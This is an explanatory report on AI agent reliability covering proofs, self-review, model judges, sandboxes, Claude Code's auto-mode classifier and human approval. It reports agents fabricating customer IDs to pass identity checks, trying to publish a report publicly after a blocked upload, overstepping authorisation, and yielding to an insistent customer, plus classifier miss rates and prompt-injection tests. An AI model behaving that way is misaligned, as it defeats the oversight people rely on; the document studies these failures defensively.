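"Formally verified" can mean many things, as Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, warns while remaining optimistic about the technique. Here the guarantee has specific bounds, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) sets out:

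- It covers 239 entry points, the places where the fuzz tests pass data into a library. Code that none of them reaches remains unproved.
- It applies to inputs smaller than 64 megabytes.
- It holds for a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Most servers and laptops use other processors, for which a compiler produces different instructions.
- It rules out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks. A library that returns the wrong answer and exits normally still satisfies it.

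The last limit is the most important for anyone who wants to prove that an agent's code does its job. A decompression library that never crashes could still return a garbled file every time. OpenNET reports that Claude went further in one case and proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format follows the published standard. That was possible because engineers had already specified the format in detail, as few business rules have been.

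Errors can also enter through software that the proof assumes is correct. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) discusses a verified program that testers ran 105 million times with Claude's help. They found no memory errors in the program's own code, but they found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered. One was in the runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

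Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who work for a verification company, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that now that proofs are easier to produce, the bottleneck is writing specifications and choosing assumptions. The shop would face a small version of this problem if an agent wrote the refund function, the formal rule and the proof together and left vouchers out of all three. The checker can verify the proof, but someone who knows the returns policy still has to read the rule.

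## Checks made by models, including self-review

Much of an agent's work has no test suite or answer key. No short program can decide whether a reply to an angry customer is fair, or whether a proof written in ordinary English holds. A scaffold can give such work to a model and ask it to look for mistakes, in one of three ways:

- **Self-review:** the model that did the work rereads it in the same conversation, with its earlier reasoning in view.
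- **A fresh copy:** the scaffold opens a new conversation with the same model and shows it only the task and the finished work.
- **A different model:** the scaffold sends the task and the work to a model with different training.

Suppose a customer insists ten times that the shop owes a $400 refund for a $40 item, and the agent gives in. If the agent reviews its decision, those ten messages are still in its context. A fresh copy of the model that sees only the order and the proposed refund will probably notice the error. But if the model misunderstands what consumer law requires, a fresh copy will too. A different model may not, although models from rival companies also share many errors, as the panels of judges showed.

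In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol (2026) tested a case much like the insistent customer. They chose a maths question that GPT-4o-mini nearly always got right, then sent a scripted reply insisting on a wrong answer. The model gave a wrong final answer in 62 of 100 runs. Fresh copies that saw only the question and the final answer approved 20.6% of the wrong answers and 72.9% of the right ones. When the scaffold required approval from four of six copies and otherwise started again, 15.6% of accepted answers were wrong, a 75% reduction in the failure rate at 6.6 times the cost. The test used a single question that the model could already answer, where a fresh copy should help most.

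### When checking is easier than producing

Review works best when recognising a right answer takes less skill than finding one. In the logic problem SAT, the solver must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a list holds. Fifty variables allow about a quadrillion combinations, but checking a proposed solution takes one pass through the list.

In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models solve SAT problems and then review their own answers. Self-review removed about two-thirds of the errors on average. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6%, and no model changed a right answer to a wrong one on more than 2.1% of the problems.

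Self-review helped less where checking an answer is about as hard as producing it. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected a wrong answer on 10.6% of questions but replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 9.3%. On tasks with no clear right answer, a model can end up changing its answer almost every time it reviews it. In the word game Codenames, where a player gives one-word clues, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell.

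A shop can expect the same difference when a reviewer checks its agent's refunds. The reviewer can easily compare a refund with the receipt, but judging whether a customer's story is believable is as hard for the reviewer as for the agent.

### The 2023 finding

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again, with no outside feedback. On 200 school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. On a test of common sense, GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. The wrong options in that test often sound relevant, and the request for a review may have pushed the model towards them.

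Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when the model should stop revising, so it never changed a correct answer. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% with the answer key, but without it the models could not reliably identify which of their answers needed changing.

Another reported gain from self-correction came from a weak first prompt. The task was to write text using a given set of words, and the original study gave the full requirements only in the review step. When the researchers moved those requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after it. Developers considering a review step should first try putting the reviewer's checklist in the agent's own instructions, which takes almost no effort.

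### What self-review adds after long reasoning

Reasoning models often reach an answer and then recheck it before they reply. *First Try Matters* (Kang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) located each point where an answer appeared in the reasoning of eight such models on five maths tests. More than 90% of the rechecks left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reasoning after the first answer used 17–48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1's checks after its first answer fixed only five failed answers, all by correcting the format.

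What improved with reasoning models, then, was mainly the first answer. That leaves a further review with fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, gives the change in accuracy as

(1 − a) × R − a × H

Here a is the accuracy before the review, R is the share of wrong answers that the review repairs, and H is the share of right answers that it spoils. The formula applies Hegde's calculation for flagged answers to every answer. If R is 40% and H is 2%, a model that starts at 80% accuracy gains 6.4 percentage points, while one that starts at 97% loses 0.7.

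Zhang tested 29 open models on three sets of questions and found that having them review their own answers lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and question set. Llama-3.1-8B, which doesn't reason at length, improved from 17.4% to 43.0% on school maths, even though the review made 19% of its right answers wrong. The reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus first got 1,220 of the 1,319 maths problems right, then corrected 27 wrong answers and changed 31 right ones to wrong. This maths result is only a rough guide, because a limit of 1,024 tokens cut much of the model's reasoning short. On a harder test of cause and effect, the same model started at 64% and gained 7.3 points.

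The wording of the review instruction also affects accuracy. Zhang compared five such instructions on yes-or-no reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least. Instructions that more strongly encouraged switching answers made more correct answers wrong than they corrected.

A model that has already reasoned at length gains little from reviewing its answer in the same conversation when it mostly gets that kind of question right. Review helps more when the work is easy to check, as with the SAT problems, where Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. It also helps when a problem is so long that the model runs out of room to reason before finishing.

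### A review loop at the Mathematical Olympiad

Problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are long in this sense, and contestants have to write full proofs. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a loop in which one model is both author and reviewer, with no tools or web search:

1. **Draft.** The model writes a proof. The prompt ranks rigour above reaching an answer and tells the model to admit what it can't prove.
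2. **Self-improvement.** The model rereads the draft and continues working on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro could use at most 32,768 tokens of reasoning per call and nearly always used them all on the draft, so this step gives it a second allowance.
3. **Bug report.** Under a grader's prompt, the model goes through the proof step by step. It separates critical errors, which break the argument, from justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete. The prompt forbids it to repair anything.
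4. **Review of the report.** The model can go over the complaints and delete mistaken ones.
5. **Revision.** The model corrects the proof and returns to step 3. If it disagrees with a complaint, it rewrites the passage to prevent the misunderstanding.
6. **Stopping.** The scaffold accepts a proof that passes the review five times. It gives up on one that keeps showing critical errors or major gaps.

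Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems from 2025 with this loop. When each model instead picked the best of 32 separate attempts, they scored 31.6%, 21.4% and 38.1%. The comparison doesn't control for computing effort, and Huang and Yang ran the loop as many times as they needed. MathArena, a group that evaluates models on maths contests, later ran the published code on a 2025 contest for university students. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94.5% with the loop and 57.7% without it, so the loop recovered 87% of the marks the model lost without it.

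The five reviews protect against random oversights, but the model can make the same mistake in all five and accept a false step. Huang and Yang didn't measure their reviewer's error rates, but they report that it seldom missed critical errors and often flagged trivial gaps. None of the three models solved Problem 6. Gemini's attempt assumed that every tile in a grid lies entirely on one side of the uncovered squares, when a tile can extend across both sides.

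### Strict reviewers and shared blind spots

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues entered a larger loop in the 2026 Olympiad and describe it in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026). It used three versions of NVIDIA's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra: the standard one and two with further training on proofs. The system wrote 384 proofs per problem, then spent up to seven more rounds revising the best ones based on the reviewers' criticisms. It accepted a proof only if all 16 reviews gave it full marks, with eight reviews coming from each specially trained version. It scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold medal cutoff.

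The team also measured the reviewers' error rates on 300 practice proofs, using a jury of three outside models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) to label each proof right or wrong. The last column shows T/F (see the section on retries), the factor by which a reviewer's acceptance multiplies the odds that a proof is right.

| Reviewer and rule | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected | Odds multiplied by |
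|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version, 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% | 2.4 |
| First trained version, 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| Second trained version, 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% | 6.9 |
| Both trained versions, 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% | 17 |
| Both trained versions, 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% | 2.4 |

The sample contained many hard cases, and the 1.1% is based on very few proofs. Even so, allowing just two dissenting reviews removed most of the benefit. Rejecting four in five correct proofs would be unworkable for most businesses, but this system could tolerate it because a rejected proof stayed in the pool for revision or later submission, whereas a false acceptance ended the search.

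One proof accepted on a practice problem relied on a symmetry that doesn't exist, and a counterexample refutes its answer. All three versions of Nemotron reviewed the proof eight times each and gave it full marks every time, so no voting rule over those 24 reviews could have caught the error. The jury of outside models gave the proof zero. The jury had no such advantage at the Olympiad itself, where both it and the system's own reviewers estimated a total of about 32 points because they gave too much credit on Problems 3 and 6. Human graders awarded one point for each of those problems.

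*Humanize Olympiad Agents* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) combines a reviewer with a proof checker. The reviewer works in a separate session. It sees the problem, the finished work and a summary of the round, but not the author's reasoning, and it can't edit anything. For physics problems, a reviewing model also makes a check that a proof checker can't. It compares the Lean translation with the original question and rejects versions that leave out a physical law or assume the answer.

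GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 of 100 research-level problems in Lean in an ordinary coding agent, which stopped making progress after about 30 hours. The full system solved 63 over 150 hours, reducing failures by 44%. It also had a library of earlier results, so the gain can't all be attributed to the reviewer. At the 2026 Olympiad, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six problems without the system, while the open model Kimi K3 solved four without it and six with it.

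### How often model judges are wrong

A language model is a poor substitute for a program when the check is a comparison the program can make. The lenient checker in the section on retries was a language model judging answers to MATH-500, and it accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. *Checking the Checkers*, the October 2026 synthesis that reports those figures, also reports that a rule-based program on the same test accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones.

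According to the synthesis, model judges generally tend to accept answers. For instance, answers that divide the judges are mostly wrong. But some judges tend to reject answers, including the strict checker from the section on retries, AceMath-7B-RM, and the specially trained Nemotron reviewers. Purpose-built judges tend to be more accurate than general models, but they fail to recognize correct answers in unusual forms.

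Average error rates can also mislead, because errors are concentrated in certain cases. One judge in the synthesis wrongly rejected 49.0% of the right answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Like the programming tests in the section on retries, it also caught a smaller share of wrong answers from a stronger model (17%) than from a weaker one (68%).

Some judge models accept answers with no content. Llama-3-70B approved a single symbol or a stock opening phrase in place of an answer 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o did so 14.6% of the time. A simple rule against empty answers would stop the crudest cases. Both models are old, but newer judges need the same test before anyone relies on them.

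### Sorting real catches from false alarms

A strict reviewer creates work for whoever has to deal with its objections. The economist Moran Koren describes this in *Theorist Toolbox* (Koren, 2026). Claude Opus 4.8 proposed results in economic theory, GPT-5.5 tried to refute them, and Koren decided which objections to accept.

Many of the objections were false alarms. GPT-5.5 flagged standard conventions as errors, required more generality than the result needed, or overstated the importance of degenerate cases. The valid objections included a concrete counterexample or identified a specific step that didn't follow. Koren checked the algebra before accepting or dismissing each objection, and used computer simulations as a further test.

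The project looked for incentives that would make university grades more informative, and the reviewer overturned three claims that Koren had initially believed. The first was that payments to instructors could discourage grade inflation while adding up to zero, so the university would pay no subsidy. GPT-5.5 showed that no smooth payment rule of the proposed kind could do this. The second was that a way of adjusting grades gave students no unfair incentive in any individual case. A small counterexample showed this was true only on average. The third was that this average result required an extra step in the calculation, but the standard method already achieved it.

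For comparison, Koren had Claude work alone, with instructions to leave no gaps and to mark anything unproved. The resulting document was the most polished but the least verified. The instructions led Claude to disclose some limitations, but a model can't mark an error it doesn't notice. The account shows that such a reviewer can catch plausible errors, but not how often, because Koren didn't count how many objections were sound and one person judged them all on one problem.

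The shop could ask its reviewer for the same kind of evidence. Each rejection would have to quote the line of the order or the clause of the returns policy that the refund conflicts with, and ordinary code could confirm that the quoted text exists before a clerk reads the rejection. If the clerk records which rejections were correct and also checks a random sample of the approved refunds, the shop will learn how often the reviewer wrongly rejects and wrongly approves refunds in its own cases.

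## Limits on what the agent may do

A guardrail limits which outputs or actions can take effect, whatever the model proposes. It can block a payment before the shop's agent sends it, whereas a check of the finished work comes too late. If the payment service refuses any refund above $100 and limits total refunds to $2,000 a day, wrong refunds can't cost the shop more than $2,000 a day.

Guardrails mainly limit the harm that failures do. They can leave the success rate unchanged, or lower it by blocking correct work. Suppose a customer is owed $40 and the agent tries to send $400. If the payment service refuses because the amount is over a cap, the task still fails unless the agent retries with the right amount.

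| Layer | What it rules out | Useful work it can block |
|---|---|---|
| Enforced output format | Malformed requests, and actions the format doesn't include | Answers that the format has no place for |
| Fixed workflow | Skipped or reordered steps | Cases that need a different order or an extra step |
| List of permitted tools | Direct use of any other tool | Tasks that need a missing tool |
| Sandbox | Access to files, networks and settings outside a boundary | Work that needs something outside, such as a download |
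| Rule-based policy | Actions that break a written rule | Legitimate exceptions to the rule |
| Classifier | Actions that a model judges dangerous or unauthorised | Safe actions that look risky |
| Human approval | Actions that a person rejects | Anything the person wrongly rejects, and all progress while the agent waits |

### Formats, workflows and tool lists

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. To enforce a format, the scaffold sets to zero the probability of every token that would break it, then rescales the rest. The model then can't produce a malformed request, so the scaffold doesn't have to reject one afterwards.

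After the rescaling, the output doesn't show whether the format excluded the model's most likely answer. Suppose that without the format, the model would ask for a photo of the damage 50% of the time, refund 30% of the time and refuse 20% of the time. If the format allows only "refund" or "refuse", and each is a single token, the agent will refund 60% of the time and refuse 40% of the time. A good format therefore includes options such as "ask the customer" and "pass to a clerk".

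In a fixed workflow, ordinary code decides the order of the steps and calls the model only inside them. The shop's code could confirm the customer's identity, look up the order, have the model apply the returns policy and then send the payment. No message from a customer can make the agent pay before the identity check. But a request to return one item and exchange another may not fit the workflow, in which case a clerk will have to take over.

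A short list of permitted tools prevents whole categories of error. An agent that only answers questions about returns doesn't need the payment tool. Removing tools can also have surprisingly little effect on performance. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of 45 tasks in Claude Code with the usual tools. It solved between 34 and 37 without the file-editing tools, and also without the shell, which lets an agent run operating system commands.

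Success held up partly because one tool can often do another's job. Without its file-editing tools, Opus 5 could still edit files through the shell. A developer who wants to prevent edits has to block them from every tool, including the shell.

### Sandboxes

A sandbox restricts an agent by having the operating system enforce limits on every program the agent starts. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (*Permission Denied*, 2026) measured how much useful work such limits prevent. They ran 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, with three attempts per task. In the strictest setting, agents could reach only approved internet domains and write only to a few folders, and they had no administrator rights.

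Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points across all 12 agents, and average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success rate but the largest rise in cost.

Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the sandbox forbade. On the other 82, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Most of that loss came from 32 tasks whose standard solution no longer worked inside the sandbox. Success on those tasks fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, while success on the remaining 50 barely changed. A company can predict much of this loss by running known solutions in its sandbox before it deploys an agent.

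The agents seldom gave up when the sandbox blocked them. They tried other approaches, such as building missing software from source. Most of the additional failures were runs that reached the time limit or ended with a wrong solution. The researchers hadn't told the agents about the limits, so listing them in the scaffold might avoid some of this wasted effort. The study measured how the restrictions affected the agents' performance but didn't test how well they protect against harm.

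A sandbox also can't prevent mistakes in the actions it permits. The shop's agent has to reach the payment service to do its job, and a sandbox that allows the connection allows a $400 refund as well as a $40 one.

### Rules, and what happens after a block

A rule-based policy can tell those two refunds apart. It runs tool checks, such as comparing the refund with the price paid, before every action. A persistent customer can't change the result, but the rules also block exceptions a clerk would usually make, such as adding the return postage to a refund.

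Limits on what an agent may do affect its success rate more in some systems than in others. In earlier work summarised by Davidovich and colleagues, CaMeL, which enforces a fixed security policy, lost several percentage points of success and used 2.8 times as many tokens. Progent, which restricts tool calls, largely kept its success rate.

An agent may fail to finish its task after one of its actions is blocked. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) had a reviewer model compare each action of a customer-service agent with the company's policy and send back any that broke it. They tested two small open models on the airline and retail tasks of *τ-bench*. The reviewer intercepted actions that broke the rules in up to 94% of conversations. Yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without a violation, and they used at least twice as many tokens as without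 the reviewer. After the reviewer intervened, they completed the task at most 21% of the time, and almost never on the harder retail tasks.

In many of the violations, the agent made up a customer's ID to get past the identity check. A fixed workflow that copies the ID from the customer's login would prevent this, so an earlier layer can sometimes prevent violations that a reviewer can't.

These results probably understate what a good policy check can do with a current model. The scaffold let an action through after three rejected attempts, so it didn't enforce a firm limit. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that nobody has independently replicated the study.

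### How Claude Code's auto mode works

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user for approval before most edits and commands. Anthropic released auto mode in March 2026 as a compromise between answering every prompt and turning the prompts off, and has since made it the default for interactive sessions. In auto mode, a second model, called the classifier, reviews actions instead of the user.

The user's rules apply first, and can allow an action, forbid it or require the agent to ask the user. If no rule applies, the agent can read files and edit most files in its project folder without the classifier's review, since programmers can inspect and reverse those edits later. The classifier reviews nearly everything else, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services.

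According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results that its tools return. The agent therefore can't persuade the classifier to approve a bad action, and hostile instructions in a web page don't reach the classifier. But the classifier also lacks context. If a user asks the agent to cancel "my job" and the agent cancels one with a particular number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or guessed it.

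According to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*, the classifier now also receives the project's written instructions. Before a command that could discard unsaved changes, it also receives information about whether there are any.

The review has two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the classifier considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. Anthropic reported the following error rates in March:

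| Review | Safe actions wrongly blocked, out of 10,000 real calls | Overeager actions missed, out of 52 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The 10,000 calls came from Anthropic staff. In the 52 overeager actions, the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. Adding the second stage removes 95% of the false rejections but more than doubles the share of overeager actions that get through.

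At a false rejection rate of 0.4%, an agent that makes 200 calls will have fewer than one wrongly blocked on average. The 17% miss rate is much less certain because it represents only about nine of 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

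### When control returns to the user

After a block, the agent receives a reason and an instruction to find a safer way without working around the refusal. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the ordinary prompts return. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier returns no verdict, the action doesn't run.

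In an unattended run, nobody can answer a prompt. Anthropic's original design ended such a run when it reached the limit on blocked actions. The current version still blocks the action but lets the agent continue.

A user can also set limits in conversation, for example by telling the agent not to publish any code. The classifier then blocks actions that break the limit until the user lifts it. But the scaffold may drop the user's message when it shortens a long conversation, so Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

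An agent that is refused one action may try a worse one. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, raises the question of what "deny" means when an agent can reach the same result another way. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an incident at the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public site. The classifier blocked the second attempt.

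False rejections also depend on how a company sets up the system. By default, the classifier treats little beyond the current project as trusted, so it may block routine internal work. To avoid this, Anthropic advises organisations to list their own code repositories, domains and storage.

### The comparison with human approval

Permission prompts should be a strong guardrail if users read each one carefully, since users know what they meant the agent to do. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this figure alone doesn't prove that people have stopped reading the prompts.

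Anthropic's August 2026 study tested this more directly. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a specially built environment. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not have run even if the tester had approved it.

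The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, a decline researchers call approval fatigue. The classifier's rate stayed level.

Requiring the testers' approval as well as the classifier's would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937. The testers approved 800 of the commands that the classifier blocked. They caught 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed, so the testers' and classifier's errors seem to be correlated.

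Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting records from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

This comparison is the weaker of the two because users chose their own mode, and those who stayed with manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flag sessions differently in the two modes, the percentages could differ even if harm were equally common overall.

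The experiment avoids that problem because it gave people and the classifier the same commands. Its main weakness is that the testers had no project of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer working on a company's live database would. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and its account of the experiment doesn't include the share of safe commands that the people or the classifier wrongly blocked.

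Still, real users would have to be more than six times as vigilant as the testers to match the classifier. The study is good evidence that the classifier does better than people who approve commands out of habit when a command is plainly dangerous, but it doesn't show that the classifier does better than careful review. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

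The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but points out that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through. Willison worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for the agent in material it reads. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, tested 72 such attacks for Anthropic, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But the success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% with permission checks switched off, so auto mode could lower it only slightly in this test.

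In a more demanding test of the classifier, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier missed 12% of them at first, and 7% after Anthropic used some of the attacks to strengthen it. Willison would like more independent confirmation, and prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

### A harder test with ambiguous requests

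*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, April 2026), an independent study, reports much less favourable results. The researchers wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting out-of-date files. The requests varied in how clearly they named the action and its target, and in whether they concerned shared systems. The researchers also placed similar items that the agent had no permission to touch beside the ones the user meant.

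Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 changes, and 142 of them went beyond what the user had authorised. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 through.

| Test | Unsafe actions | Share missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March: artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, August: planted dangerous commands | 1,053 | 11% |
| Anthropic, March: real overeager actions | 52 | 17% |
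| Ji and colleagues: actions that the classifier reviewed | 91 | 70% |
| Ji and colleagues: all actions | 142 | 81% |

Part of the gap comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. More than a third of the changes were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode normally allows, and all 51 unsafe edits went through. In these tests, an edit could do as much damage as a command because the folder held records that controlled live systems.

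Even among the dangerous actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70%, probably in large part because the danger wasn't clear from the command itself. People can often recognise a destructive command from its wording, but a command to delete a colleague's old file looks just like one to delete the user's own. Only the result of an earlier lookup may show whose file it is, and the classifier doesn't receive that result. Anthropic had warned in its launch announcement, *Auto mode for Claude Code*, that risky actions might get through when the user's intent was ambiguous or the classifier lacked context.

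The figures also differ because the cases were collected differently. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions were ones that an employee had rejected or someone had flagged afterwards. They don't include overreach that nobody noticed, so the 17% may be too low. Ji and colleagues deliberately looked for hard cases, so their 81% doesn't estimate how often auto mode fails in everyday use. They tested one model on four kinds of simulated task, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier.

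The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed, compared with 0.4% in Anthropic's sample of ordinary work. When Ji and colleagues ran the same requests with permission checks switched off, the agent completed 29.7% of the tasks safely, compared with 32.8% in auto mode. Auto mode stopped 19% of the unsafe actions but prevented only about 4% of the task failures.

Clearer requests would help more than a stricter classifier in many of these cases. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five agent-model combinations on 2,208 versions of 69 maintenance tasks, with no approval step. In 56–68% of the runs in which an agent acted, it changed the wrong thing or did more than the user wanted. Agents changed the wrong thing mainly because the request didn't clearly identify its target, and they tended to guess when they could have asked.

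### Approvals that people read

Programmers' own accounts suggest that approval fatigue affects careful people too. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Among the others, 67% did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who didn't (70% and 43%), possibly because the best informed also rely on agents the most.

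Unclear approval prompts are partly why user review fails. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most products show the user a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them, usually because the user had switched on automatic approval, and sometimes because the prompt didn't explain what the command would do.

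People do better with a few requests in plain language. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the user's request. Participants who approved every action separately stopped 59.6% of those overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

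That is more than four times the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, but the tasks were very different. Yan's participants answered only 18 prompts and had good reason to stay alert, because so many of the actions were out of bounds.

Letting people set their own rules in advance worked less well. Participants in another group in Yan's study each set four rules, for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and the share of overreach stopped was about 20 percentage points lower. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the assistant asked about. Yan added some participants to this group after random assignment had ended, so the size of the difference is less certain.

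Users also seem to give larger decisions more attention. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of single actions, though many of those rejections may be requests for changes.

The shop could therefore leave small refunds to its rules and the payment cap, and send a clerk only the few above the cap. Each request should include the amount, the customer, the price paid and the reason, in plain words. The shop can occasionally add a fake refund request that is obviously wrong to measure how many its clerks still catch at the end of a long day.

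## What the added reliability costs and where it pays

Those clerks are often the most expensive part of the scaffold. The shop also pays for extra model calls and for the engineering behind each check. The scaffold adds delay, and its checks block some correct work.

Extra calls are the easiest cost to count. A vote over five attempts costs five times as much as one. How much the extra calls improve reliability depends heavily on the check. Zhao and colleagues' checking program removed about 98% of the failures with 58% more calls, while Watts and Sokol's fresh copies removed 75% at 6.6 times the cost.

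Retries also add delay, because each one starts only after the previous attempt fails. If an attempt takes two minutes, a result that passes on the fifth try arrives after ten. Most businesses seem able to accept such delays. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams. About two-thirds of the builders who answered the question about response times could accept minutes or longer. Only five of the 20 teams needed real-time answers, for instance for agents that talk to customers by phone.

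Each new task needs more engineering work, because a check for refunds is little use for stock orders. In regulated fields, some of the interviewed teams spent months collecting and labelling test cases. Changing the model also adds work, because a team's prompts and tests gradually come to depend on how one model behaves. When new models broke some workflows, teams had to keep the old model running beside the new one.

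The loss from blocked work changes as models improve. The table is based on a hypothetical check that catches 90% of wrong results and rejects 5% of right ones.

| Chance that the model is right | Results the check rejects | Rejected results that were right | Wrong results stopped, per 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 22% | 18% | 180 |
| 95% | 9% | 51% | 45 |
| 99% | 6% | 85% | 9 |

With the most accurate model, most cases that reach a clerk would be false alarms. The check may still be worth running if a wrong refund costs enough.

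### A cheap model with checks, or a better model

Let C be the cost of producing one finished result, w the share of finished results that are wrong, and L the loss from each wrong one. The expected cost of a task is then

C + wL

If the scaffold retries until a check accepts the work, the symbols from the section on retries give

C = (a + c) / s and w = (1 − p)F / s, where s = pT + (1 − p)F

Here a is the price of an attempt and c the price of running the check.

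Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) gives realistic prices for two models. On the company's Intelligence Index, a collection of tests, GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.72 per task and GPT-6 Astra cost $3.26, and their scores were one point apart. If the gap on refunds were equally small, the shop would have little reason to pay for Astra. Suppose instead that a model at the lower price gets 80% of the shop's refunds right and one at the higher price gets 95%. Also assume that a check costs $0.10 and accepts 95% of right results, and that a good check accepts 10% of wrong results while a weak one accepts 50%.

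| Option | Cost to produce | Wrong results | Total if an error costs $10 | Total if an error costs $50 | Total if an error costs $500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap model, one attempt | $0.72 | 20% | $2.72 | $10.72 | $100.72 |
| Cheap model, weak check | $0.95 | 11.6% | $2.12 | $6.77 | $59.09 |
| Cheap model, good check | $1.05 | 2.6% | $1.31 | $2.33 | $13.87 |
| Better model, one attempt | $3.26 | 5% | $3.76 | $5.76 | $28.26 |
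| Better model, good check | $3.70 | 0.6% | $3.76 | $3.98 | $6.46 |

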